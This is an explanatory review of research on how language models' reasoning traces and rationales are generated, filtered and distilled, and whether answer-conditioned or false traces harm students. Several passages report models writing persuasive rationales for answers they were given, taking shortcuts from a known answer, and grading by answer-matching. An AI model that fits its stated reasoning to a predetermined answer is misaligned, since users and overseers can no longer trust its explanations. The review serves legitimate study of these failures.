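If the simulator is right 60% of the time without the rationales and 75% with them, the rationales score 0.15. On all four of the paper's datasets, rationales from contrastive decoding scored higher than human-written ones, which scored higher than those from greedy decoding. But a rationale that only states the answer also helps the simulator, and so does one that is persuasive but false. The score is called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), but the formula Wang and colleagues print is just the difference between the two accuracies, with no adjustment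 for rationales that give the answer away. Such giveaways may partly explain why the contrastive-decoding rationales outscored the human-written ones.

### What SCOTT's students learned

The students were T5 models with 3 billion parameters, and they learned to write a rationale and then an answer. Training on the teacher's rationales uses the ordinary loss, summed over the tokens of the rationale and the answer:

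$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{factual}} = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

A student trained in this way can still learn to go straight from question to answer and treat the rationale as decoration. To discourage that, the researchers had the teacher explain a wrong answer *a′* as if it were correct. They gave the student the resulting rationale *r′* and trained it to produce the wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

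The sum covers only the answer tokens, so the student learns to follow the misleading rationale but not to write one. A keyword at the start of each example marks its type, and the total loss is the sum of the losses for the two types.

This recipe works only because the teacher will also explain wrong answers. An explanation that fits its answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and even weaker evidence that the intermediate statements in the explanation are true.

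Over five training runs, a simulator could generally predict students' answers better from their rationales when the students had learned from contrastive decoding, and the counterfactual loss improved its predictions further. Accuracy stayed about the same. The student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate than the rest, but its answers mostly didn't depend on its rationales. When the researchers randomly replaced half of the tokens in those rationales, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points. The same change reduced accuracy more for students trained on contrastive rationales, especially those trained with the counterfactual loss. Larger students were more accurate and depended less on their rationales.

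Wang and colleagues present this dependence as a way to debug a model by correcting its rationale to improve its answer. When they gave the students rationales that the teacher had written from the correct answer, accuracy rose, especially for the students that followed their rationales most closely. Some of that gain may have come from rationales that revealed the correct answer. A student that follows its rationale closely will also follow a false one, and none of these experiments checked whether the students' rationales were true.

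### The same questions with and without the answer

Because SCOTT's teacher always had the answer, the experiment can't show whether the answer made its rationales better or worse. Ling and colleagues tested four recent models both with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Under each condition, each model wrote step-by-step reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets. The researchers scored the reasoning with ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures of reasoning quality. One measure, external hallucination, compares a trace with a reference solution and is available for GSM8K and for eSNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Higher scores mean less hallucination.

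| Model | eSNLI, answer shown | eSNLI, answer hidden | GSM8K, answer shown | GSM8K, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

No gap exceeds 0.02, and the gaps run in opposite directions on the two datasets. When Ling and colleagues pooled four other ROSCOE measures, including how well each step matches the problem, showing the answer lowered quality on GSM8K by 0.003 to 0.010 for all four models. It raised quality on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, by 0.004 to 0.009. They attribute this gain to the scoring. On CosmosQA, ROSCOE compares each step with a text that includes the correct option, and a model that has seen that option tends to copy it.

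Seeing the correct answer didn't make the models better at spotting errors either. In a separate test, they judged whether each step was valid in maths solutions that contained a planted mistake. Adding a line with the correct final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and had a negligible effect in the twelfth.

Ling and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the answer does not cause flawed reasoning, but their data don't fully support this. They dropped GSM8K from a later experiment because models already scored close to the maximum on it, so seeing the answer gave them little they couldn't work out themselves. The case for showing answers is strongest on questions that a model gets wrong, and this comparison has few of those. ROSCOE also scores resemblance to a text, so it can miss a false number in an otherwise familiar sentence.

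*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, comes closer to the disputed cases. It separates the questions each model could answer unaided from those it couldn't, gives the model the correct answer to both kinds, and compares its rationales step by step with reference reasoning. The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets of multi-hop questions, which require joining several facts. The reference reasoning for HotpotQA comes from a companion dataset called R4C. The rationales often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model had answered correctly by itself.

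Multi-hop questions show how this can happen. Suppose a question asks in which country a film's director was born, and the answer is Austria. The model has to name the director, but the answer doesn't identify them. The model could name the wrong director and still reach the correct answer if that person was also born in Austria. The study found that incorrect rationales commonly left out key facts, used faulty reasoning, or added irrelevant steps.

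A rationale that differs from the annotators' may still be correct, since the model may know a valid line of reasoning that they didn't write down. But when the model also received the supporting evidence, its rationales for HotpotQA became substantially more accurate, which suggests that missing facts had caused many of the failures. The evidence helped less on MuSiQue, and its effect was less consistent. MuSiQue questions can require chaining up to four facts, so a model with all the right passages can still combine them incorrectly.

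MuSiQue also stands out in *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), which examines systems where one model passes its rationale to another. In a small audit, 8 of the 11 unfaithful rationales came from MuSiQue. Replacing the names in rationales with wrong ones changed the verdict on whether the evidence supported the answer for 37.5% of two-step questions and 48.5% of four-step questions. The paper recommends treating a rationale as a set of claims to verify against the evidence, even once the system has an answer.

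### Repairing failed attempts

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer on problems that the teacher almost never solves, where the answer should help most. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the training problems were 919 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. More sampling alone doesn't recover every hard problem. On the 2025 exam, the teacher failed about 13% of them in all 64 attempts.

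HEAL first collects 30 answer-blind attempts per problem and keeps the correct ones. If fewer than 15 are correct, the teacher makes 30 more attempts with the answer in its prompt. If at most one of the original 30 was correct, HEAL also tries to repair failed attempts. It takes ten of them and looks for the point where each went wrong, using entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about its next token. Writing *H*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) for the average entropy over step *t* and *L* for the number of steps, the repair point is one step before the largest rise in the first third of the trace:

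$$t^* = \arg\max_{1 < t < L/3} \left[H(s_t) - H(s_{t-1})\right] - 1$$

HEAL keeps the text up to that point and has the teacher continue it, given the correct answer, 20 times for each failed attempt. The teacher therefore wrote the beginning of each repaired trace without the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues expected some of these traces to cheat, and give "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36" as an example. Their filter looks for a step that comes out of nowhere and suddenly makes the answer obvious. For each step it computes

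$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator of HEAL's ratio is the step's perplexity, which is high when the step was hard to predict from the preceding text. The denominator is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer after the step, plus 0.01. This likelihood term is close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. A routine step with a perplexity of 2 that leaves the answer's negative log-likelihood at 2.0 gets a ratio of about 1. A surprising step with a perplexity of 8 that lowers it to 0.1 gets about 73. HEAL ignores the last two steps, where a trace normally states its result, scores the trace by its highest remaining ratio, and discards the worst 20% of traces.

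To see whether this removed the right ones, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 30 random traces from each group.

| Group of traces | Valid | Minor gap | Invalid reasoning | Shortcut from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer in the prompt, before filtering | 21 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer in the prompt, after filtering | 25 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired, before filtering | 17 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
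| Repaired, after filtering | 23 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Discarded by the filter | 8 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Before filtering, 5 of 30 traces written with the answer in the prompt and 8 of 30 repaired traces were invalid or shortcuts, compared with 1 of 30 answer-blind traces. The repaired traces come from the hardest problems, where any writer would make more mistakes, so the extra errors can't all be attributed to showing the answer. The number of bad repaired traces fell from 8 to 3 after filtering, but with samples this small that could be chance. The discarded traces are stronger evidence that the filter works, since 17 of 30 were bad. The other 13 were acceptable but were discarded because the filter treats every surprising step as suspect, and some of those steps are real insights.

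The judge, GPT-5.4, had the correct answer in its prompt, which may have made it lenient. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested how well models judge maths solutions that have a correct answer but a trivial flaw in the reasoning. Some frontier models scored as low as 48%, although they solved the same problems almost perfectly. They often worked out the answer and looked for a match instead of checking each step. People were only 6% worse at grading such solutions than at solving the problems. HEAL's invalid traces also reach the correct answer, so the judge may have passed some that a careful human reader would reject.

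The mixture worked well as training data. About 39% of the final traces came from prompts that included the answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 58.90% over five benchmarks after training on the mixture, and 51.12% after training on correct answer-blind traces from a comparable number of attempts. Without the filter, HEAL's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 53.96% to 42.08%, and its scores on the other benchmarks fell by about 2 to 4 points. HEAL also trains in three stages of rising difficulty, and removing the stages lowered the 2024 AIME score nearly as much as removing the filter. Answers can evidently help produce useful traces for hard problems, but HEAL also needed the filter and staged training, and its unfiltered traces provide no evidence that the answer alone reduced errors.

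### Checking the steps against something else

If the answer constrains only the end of a trace, reducing false steps requires checking the intermediate ones. Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, does this by comparing traces. It collects five traces written without seeing the answer, removes steps that have little in common with the others, and writes a new trace from what remains. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, CRAFT raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 44.1% with a single ordinary trace to 63.2%, compared with 57.6% for a majority vote over ten traces. The method relies on errors varying from trace to trace while correct steps recur, and Ling and colleagues warn that it can amplify a mistake that most of the traces share.

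Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, take the intermediate steps from a running program. Their method, MIMIC, starts with problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and programs known to solve them. A language model rewrites each problem as an everyday story without programming terms and generates varied inputs. MIMIC then adds commands to the program that record important values as it runs. The model receives the story, the recorded values and the final output, and turns them into written reasoning.

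For the twelve pens at 3 for £2, such a program would record four groups, £2 per group and a total of £8. A model given only the £8 can write that four of the pens are free. Given the full record, it would have to contradict two of the recorded values to make the same claim. A MIMIC trace is still answer-conditioned, because the model writing it is given the answer, but the model is also given the steps a correct procedure took to reach that answer.

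The record covers quantities and states, but a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, still writes the sentences that connect them. Zhang and colleagues call their traces "hallucination-mitigated", and they evaluate them mainly by training student models. After fine-tuning on about 114,000 examples, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 58.9% to 61.6% on general reasoning tests and from 64.2% to 65.0% on maths. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters improved more in maths, from 54.5% to 63.0%. Training on the original Codeforces problems lowered Qwen3-4B's averages to 45.1% and 43.4%, but that comparison mostly tests the effect of rewriting the problems as stories.

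The paper's reinforcement-learning experiments are a better test of the recorded values. With a reward for the final answer only, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.8% on general reasoning and 69.4% on maths. When the reward also counted how many of the program's intermediate values the model got right, the averages rose to 65.2% and 70.5%, while coding fell from 48.0% to 47.5%. These modest gains suggest that correct intermediate values carry information that the final answer lacks, at least for problems that a program can solve, which exclude commonsense questions such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries.

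In medicine, too, the steps are mostly facts rather than calculations, and the remaining check is a human reader. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*, built MMedBench, a collection of 53,566 medical exam questions in six languages. They gave GPT-4 each question with its options and the correct choice, and asked it to act as a doctor and explain the choice in 100 words. Three annotators checked 200 of the test rationales in each language, and 94.7% passed.

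This is far better than the 48% that supported the answer under SCOTT's greedy decoding, though the questions and criteria differ. To pass, a rationale had to be consistent with the correct answer and give the logic behind it instead of just repeating it. Neither criterion tests whether each medical statement is true, so an explanation that names the right drug but gives the wrong mechanism could pass both.

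Without the answers, GPT-4 got about three-quarters of the MMedBench questions right. If 94.7% of its rationales pass, then for at least about a fifth of the questions, it wrote an acceptable explanation of an answer it would not have chosen. As with RAVR's geothermal example, the answer may have helped GPT-4 recall the right facts, or GPT-4 may have fitted the facts to the answer.

Adding the rationales to the training data raised the accuracy of Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, from 58.72% to 62.79%. Two other models gained more than 2 points each. The annotators did not check the 45,048 rationales in the training set that these models learned from.

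## Does copying a strong model's full reasoning pass on its hallucinations?

An answer-blind trace from a strong reasoning model is usually long and exploratory. Like SCOTT's rationales, it can reach the correct answer and still contain false statements, including some that the model later retracts.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give an example of a reasoning trace that reaches the right answer but contains false statements. Asked which island separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara, a model first named the waterfalls as the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls, then wrote "No wait", replaced Bridal Veil with the American Falls, and correctly answered Goat Island. But it didn't correct its claim that the island is sometimes called part of the "Niagara National Forests". No such forests exist, and Goat Island is in a state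 park. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept this trace, and a student model fine-tuned on it would learn to reproduce the false statements too.

### What models retain from their own false statements

Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to repeat the false parts. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than by distillation. Each model wrote eight traces per question and was rewarded for correct final answers, with no check on the reasoning. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which covers stories and articles. The models had already been trained on the QuALITY texts and had to answer from memory.

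For each training question, GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in one trace with a correct answer, using the story or a web search to check it. It then wrote a multiple-choice question with the false statement as the option to count. If a trace placed Mount Everest in Arizona, the question would ask where Everest is and offer Arizona and three alternatives. The researchers put these questions to copies of the model saved at different points in training. Number the copies in order, and let *a*<sub>*j*</sub> be 1 if copy *j* picks the false option and 0 otherwise. If copy *k* is the last one from before the model trained on the statement and copy *n* is the final one, the memorization score is

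$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{k+1} + a_{k+2} + \dots + a_n}{n - k} - a_k$$

The score is average recall after the training step minus recall just before it. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B picked the false option 41.15% of the time before the step and 44.86% after, so its score is 3.71 points.

For comparison, the researchers collected false statements from traces that the models wrote for 1,000 questions outside the training set.

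| Dataset | Score for rewarded false statements | Score for held-out false statements |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 5.66 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | 4.83 | 0.17 |

All six models showed the increase on both datasets. GRPO makes traces with wrong final answers less probable, and false statements from those traces scored between −3.01 and 1.15. Writing a false statement did not cause the increase by itself, so the reward seems to be the cause.

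The increase is modest, and it adds to a tendency the models already had. Before the relevant training step, they picked the false option 61–80% of the time on QuALITY and 35–48% on TriviaQA, where guessing would give 25%. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that picking an option in a test is not the same as writing it unprompted in free text. But the probability of writing the false statement in response to the original question also jumped after the reward, and recall generally held up through a second pass over the training data. The true answer happened to be among the options for 39 of 200 sampled TriviaQA questions. On those 39, true choices fell from 27 to 15 and false choices rose from 8 to 14.

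Models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When "None of the above" replaced one of the alternatives, they chose it 7.23 points less often after training. For held-out statements, the average change was 0.07 points.

The traces contained many false statements that a model could learn. In samples of 200 correct traces per model, 25–55% of sentences contained a hallucinated fact. The rates were 27–46% on TriviaQA and 44–55% on QuALITY. The TriviaQA figures are less reliable because the labelling model did not search the web.

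Before reinforcement learning, Atmakuru and Goyal fine-tuned the QuALITY models on short explanations that GPT-4.1-mini wrote while seeing the correct answer and the full story. The models then had to write similar explanations without seeing either, and about half of their sentences contained something the story did not support. The researchers did not test training on explanations written without the answer, so the high rate can't be attributed to GPT-4.1-mini seeing the answer. It could equally be because the models couldn't see the story.

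### Why taking a statement back doesn't help

On TriviaQA, Atmakuru and Goyal compared false statements a model later corrected with ones it did not correct. The average memorization scores were 3.8 and 3.9 points. No model's gap exceeded 0.18 points, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. A manual check found that about nine in ten of the labels were right, so labelling errors could hide a small difference, but probably not a large one.

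This is unsurprising, because rewarding the final answer makes the whole trace more probable. If the model writes that Everest is in Arizona and then "No, wait", training reinforces both sentences, and reinforcing the correction does not cancel the reinforcement of the error. Removing all such passages from the data could also have a drawback. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalizing every false statement might suppress the exploration that helps models solve maths problems.

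Memorization was strongest on the hardest questions, where few of the eight traces reached the right answer. A possible reason is the way GRPO sets the strength of each update. It compares a trace's reward *r* with the rewards of the other traces for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and only one of eight traces reaches the correct answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. That trace's advantage, its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is 2.65. If seven traces reach the correct answer, each has an advantage of only 0.38. A false statement in the only trace with a correct answer is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in any of those seven. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a common safeguard, lowered the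 memorization score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

These results apply to distillation only by inference, because the models learned from their own traces. The inference has some support, since fine-tuning also raises the probability of every token in an accepted trace, and a correctness filter ignores the steps just as this reward does. But fine-tuning normally gives all accepted traces the same weight, so the extra effect on hard questions may not occur in distillation. A stronger teacher may also write fewer false statements. On TriviaQA, 42% of Qwen3-4B's sentences contained one, compared with 27% of Qwen3-14B's. However, a teacher's false statements can be new to the student, whereas these models were repeating false statements they already tended to make.

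### Direct evidence on distillation

Zhan, Jing and colleagues argue in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) that distillation can pass on overconfidence. In their method, a student writes text and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each token. They made some teachers hard to learn from by fine-tuning them to diverge from a smaller model while remaining good at their tasks. One such teacher, a version of Gemma-3-12B, still scored 79.1% on CommonsenseQA, but its student, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 68.9% to 27.6%.

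Zhan and colleagues then read the students' answers to questions the students had solved before distillation. Many answers were fluent but false, most often on questions that needed factual knowledge. The researchers hypothesize that reinforcement learning had trained the teachers to guess when unsure, and that distillation passed this habit on to the students. They did not measure a hallucination rate, and the students they examined had learned from teachers altered to cause failure, so it is unclear how often an ordinary teacher has this effect.

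When an ordinary teacher was given a correct and an incorrect trace by the student for the same question, its probabilities favoured the incorrect one in 22–66% of cases, depending on the models and the task. A teacher can therefore steer a student towards bad reasoning even when the teacher could solve the problem itself.

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, report a benefit from distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning treats one next token as right and all others as wrong. After "The student did well in", for instance, it might reward only "physics", although "maths" and "arts" would also be reasonable. The researchers argue that this breeds overconfidence, and they added a second loss that trains the student to match a larger teacher's probabilities for all the possible tokens:

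$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and tested them on summarizing news articles. With the largest weight α they tried for each student, a measure of whether the article supports the summary rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points on XSUM, a set of BBC articles. A different measure of hallucination rose by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B but fell by 1.5 for Llama-2-7B. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

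The result also doesn't favour copying reasoning traces. It involved no reasoning, and full-trace distillation normally gives the student only the teacher's text, without the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens. Nguyen and colleagues blame this kind of training target for overconfidence.

Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, did train students on reasoning traces. The task was to decide whether one event in a text caused another, and small models tended to see causes everywhere. The researchers measured this bias as the difference in accuracy between pairs of events with and without a causal link:

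$$\text{CHR} = \text{Acc}_{\text{causal}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

A model that always answers yes labels every causal pair correctly and every other pair incorrectly, so its Causal Hallucination Rate (CHR) is 100%. Llama-3.1-8B wrote detailed traces for the training data, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. The student then received each trace and rewrote it in its own words.

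After training on the rewritten traces, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate fell from 83.54% to 6.26%, while its mean accuracy rose from 52.97% to 66.00%. These figures imply that its accuracy fell from about 95% to 69% on causal pairs and rose from about 11% to 63% on non-causal pairs. Fine-tuning on the yes-or-no labels alone did not reduce the bias much, so the written reasoning helped. Longer traces with more explanation of the passage helped most.

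| Work | What the student learned from | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Token probabilities from a teacher altered to resist distillation | Accuracy and the content of failed answers | Accuracy collapsed, with many confident false answers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Instruction data and a teacher's token probabilities | Whether articles support the summaries | Small and mixed improvements |
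| Zhao and Yan | Correct traces from an 8-billion-parameter model, rewritten by the student | Bias towards seeing a causal link | Large reduction |

The three studies use "hallucination" to mean different things, so their results don't really conflict. A student can lose its bias towards answering yes and still invent details in its explanations, which Zhao and Yan's measure would miss. None of the three counted false statements in a student's reasoning after it copied a strong teacher's full traces, which is the measurement that would settle the question.

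### Rewarding true claims instead of correct answers

In chemistry, software can count false statements in reasoning automatically. For example, if a trace mentions a molecule's carboxylic acid group, software can check whether the molecule's structure includes one. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, did this for models that design and describe molecules. They counted a group mentioned in a trace as fabricated if it was absent from the question, the model's answer and any reference answer.

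The researchers measured how often one model, Chem-R, fabricated claims at different stages of its training. Before any chemistry training, 34.7% of its claims were fabricated. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry problems with written reasoning reduced this to 22.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers left the rate at 22.6%, as expected, since a true trace and a false one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. The researchers then continued training but rewarded a correct answer only if the software found no fabrication in the trace. The rate fell to 4.3%, with no measurable loss in task performance.

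This is good evidence that checking the claims matters, although the true improvement may be smaller, because the same software set the reward and measured the outcome, and it recognizes only certain kinds of claims. The new model also wrote its complete answer inside the trace more often, in 22% of cases instead of 14%. Li and colleagues suggest this could be a shortcut, since a model that chooses a molecule early can make its later claims fit it.

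Traces could contain fabrications even when the final answer was correct. When the original Chem-R generated molecules from descriptions, about 31% of its exactly correct answers had traces with at least one fabricated claim. One of these traces mentioned nitrogen atoms, although the molecule had none.

The answers often didn't depend on these claims. In 669 responses with correct answers, replacing the names of chemical groups in the trace with wrong ones made 5.1% of the answers wrong. The same change in the question made 41.3% wrong. Errors in intermediate results mattered more. Among responses that included a draft of the molecule in chemical notation, replacing the draft with a wrong structure made 11.4% of the answers wrong, twice as many as changing the group names.

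### Do false traces lower a student's accuracy?

In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, write 64 solutions to each problem, then sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They fine-tuned smaller models on only the correct solutions, only the incorrect ones, or solutions written by people. The table shows the best accuracy Gemma-2-2B reached. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and Countdown involves combining given numbers to reach a target.

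| Test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

The wrong-answer traces beat human solutions on all three tests where the researchers could compare them. The gain was substantial on GSM8K but only about ten problems out of 500 on MATH. Correct-answer traces did better than wrong-answer traces on every test except GSM8K, and much better on Countdown, where the exact sequence of operations matters.

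Chandra and colleagues think text from a related model is easier to learn because it is closer to what the student would write. Having Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions raised the student's MATH score from 17% to 20%, which supports this. The wrong-answer traces also contained a lot of sound reasoning. In a small manual sample, six of ten wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of ten correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed.

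One flawed trace concerned a student who must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. If the student takes both maths courses, there are three choices for the fourth course. If the student takes only one, the other two courses must come from the remaining three subjects, which gives three combinations for each maths course. The model wrongly counted the ways to choose one of those three subjects instead of two, but that number is also three, so it still reached the correct total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

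Training on thoroughly false reasoning did lower the student's accuracy. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed them with traces that reached correct answers. The student's MATH score fell from 23% with none of the false solutions in the training data to 18% when they made up a quarter of it, 14% at half, and 8% when the data contained nothing else.

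In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the content of traces separately from their structure. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. They also fine-tuned it on the same number of traces with wrong answers.

| Training traces | Average score on four maths tests |
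|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| Reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

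Most of the 3.2-point gap between correct and wrong answers comes from the 2024 AIME, where the difference is three problems out of 30. Breaking the order and connection of the steps lowered scores much more. The students still wrote long responses with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", but they referred to earlier steps that did not exist.

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect, but this is too strong. The score collapsed when all the digits were random, and a step from another problem changes a trace's content as well as its structure. Random digits are also a mild test of false content, because the student could already do arithmetic and random errors don't teach it any particular wrong belief. A teacher that is mistaken about a fact, however, may repeat the same mistake in many traces.

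Such a mistake would not show up in maths scores, and it can fail to show up even in tests of factual knowledge. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, the training that strengthened false statements also raised average accuracy on new questions, by 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 on TriviaQA over two passes through the data. A student's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its training traces were true. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the traces were false either, since traces with correct answers sometimes make a student worse.

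## Do models trained on answer-conditioned traces reason worse?

Lee and colleagues studied how a trace with a correct answer can harm a student when the trace's writer saw that answer beforehand. This effect is hard to isolate in other methods because STaR's hinted traces come from harder questions than its other traces, and HEAL also relies on a filter and staged training. Lee and colleagues kept the writer, problems, correctness filter and training recipe the same and changed only the prompt.

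### The experiment

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on its own reasoning traces. For each maths problem, it generated two traces with the answer hidden and two with a prompt that showed the answer and asked the model to reach it. The researchers kept the first correct trace of each kind and used only the 935 problems that had both. They then trained one copy of the model on each kind of trace, with a single pass through the 935 examples in batches of 48, or about 20 parameter updates.

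The table gives the two students' accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The penalty is the difference between their accuracies. Minerva contains university-level science and maths problems, and MBPP+ and HumanEval+ contain short programming problems. For the programming tests, the students trained on traces for programming problems instead.

| Test | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Penalty |
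|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |

Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on its own answer-blind traces therefore barely changed its score, while training on answer-conditioned traces made it worse than it had been before. There was no penalty on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, but the penalty was about 20 points on the two hardest. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the penalty there was between 26.7 and 28.3 points in all three runs.

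The programming results are less certain. The penalty on MBPP+ varied from 5.3 to 11.9 points between runs, and the gap on HumanEval+ is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The writer was also given more information than in maths, because the "answer" to a programming problem was a complete reference program. Of the answer-conditioned traces, 92.1% repeated a fragment of that program word for word, compared with 12.2% of the answer-blind ones. All the programs in the training data passed their tests.

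Trace length does not explain the penalty. Answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which might have taught the students to reason less. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student on the result. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500, losing almost nothing even though cutting a trace can leave a gap between the reasoning and the answer. The same control in programming gave 70.7% on MBPP+, against 59.2% with answer-conditioned traces.

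### Answers that come too early

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in the position of the answer. For a trace *z*, let pos(*z*) be the point at which the correct answer first appears, as a fraction of the trace's length. The answer-first rate of a set of traces *C* is the share in which that point falls within the first 20%:

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{z \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{pos}(z) < 0.2\right]$$

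The bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the answer £8 first appears 150 words into a trace of 1,000 words, its position is 0.15 and the trace counts as answer-first.

Of the answer-blind traces, 26.6% were answer-first, compared with 47.4% of the answer-conditioned ones. The median first mention of the answer came 59% of the way through the answer-blind traces and 30% of the way through the answer-conditioned ones. The measure is rough, since a short answer such as 8 can appear early by coincidence, and a model can solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking. This is probably why so many answer-blind traces count as answer-first.

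The answer-conditioned student also stated its final answer early more often than the answer-blind student (48.7% versus 36.5% of traces) when both solved MATH-500 problems without seeing any answers. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. Part of this gap arises because the answer-conditioned student wrote longer responses, whose first 20% covers more text. When Lee and colleagues counted early answers within a fixed number of characters, the gap on these problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

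The student's mistakes fit the proposed mechanism better. The answer-conditioned student stated its answer early in 74.2% of its incorrect traces and 44.7% of its correct ones. It may have been guessing early and then arguing for the guess, although early answers could also be more common on hard problems for some other reason. Xu, Qi and Xu, in *Preemptive Answer “Attacks” on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that even without extra training, models reason significantly worse on a broad range of datasets when given an answer first. A student that starts with a guess is in a similar position.

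Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that never reached an answer. The answer-conditioned student produced no usable answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems where both finished, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points less accurate. Although it had learned from shorter traces, it wrote longer ones. Lee and colleagues think it had learned to write towards a known answer and, without one, kept writing without settling on a result. The loss in accuracy was largest with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but it persisted with a limit of 32,000.

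### Which traces do the damage

If early answers cause the harm, training on the traces that contain them should hurt most. Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. Because the two groups contain different problems, the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind traces for each group's problems. The scores are for MATH-500, from one run each.

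| Problems in the training set | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 problems with an early answer in the answer-conditioned trace | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| 497 other problems | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

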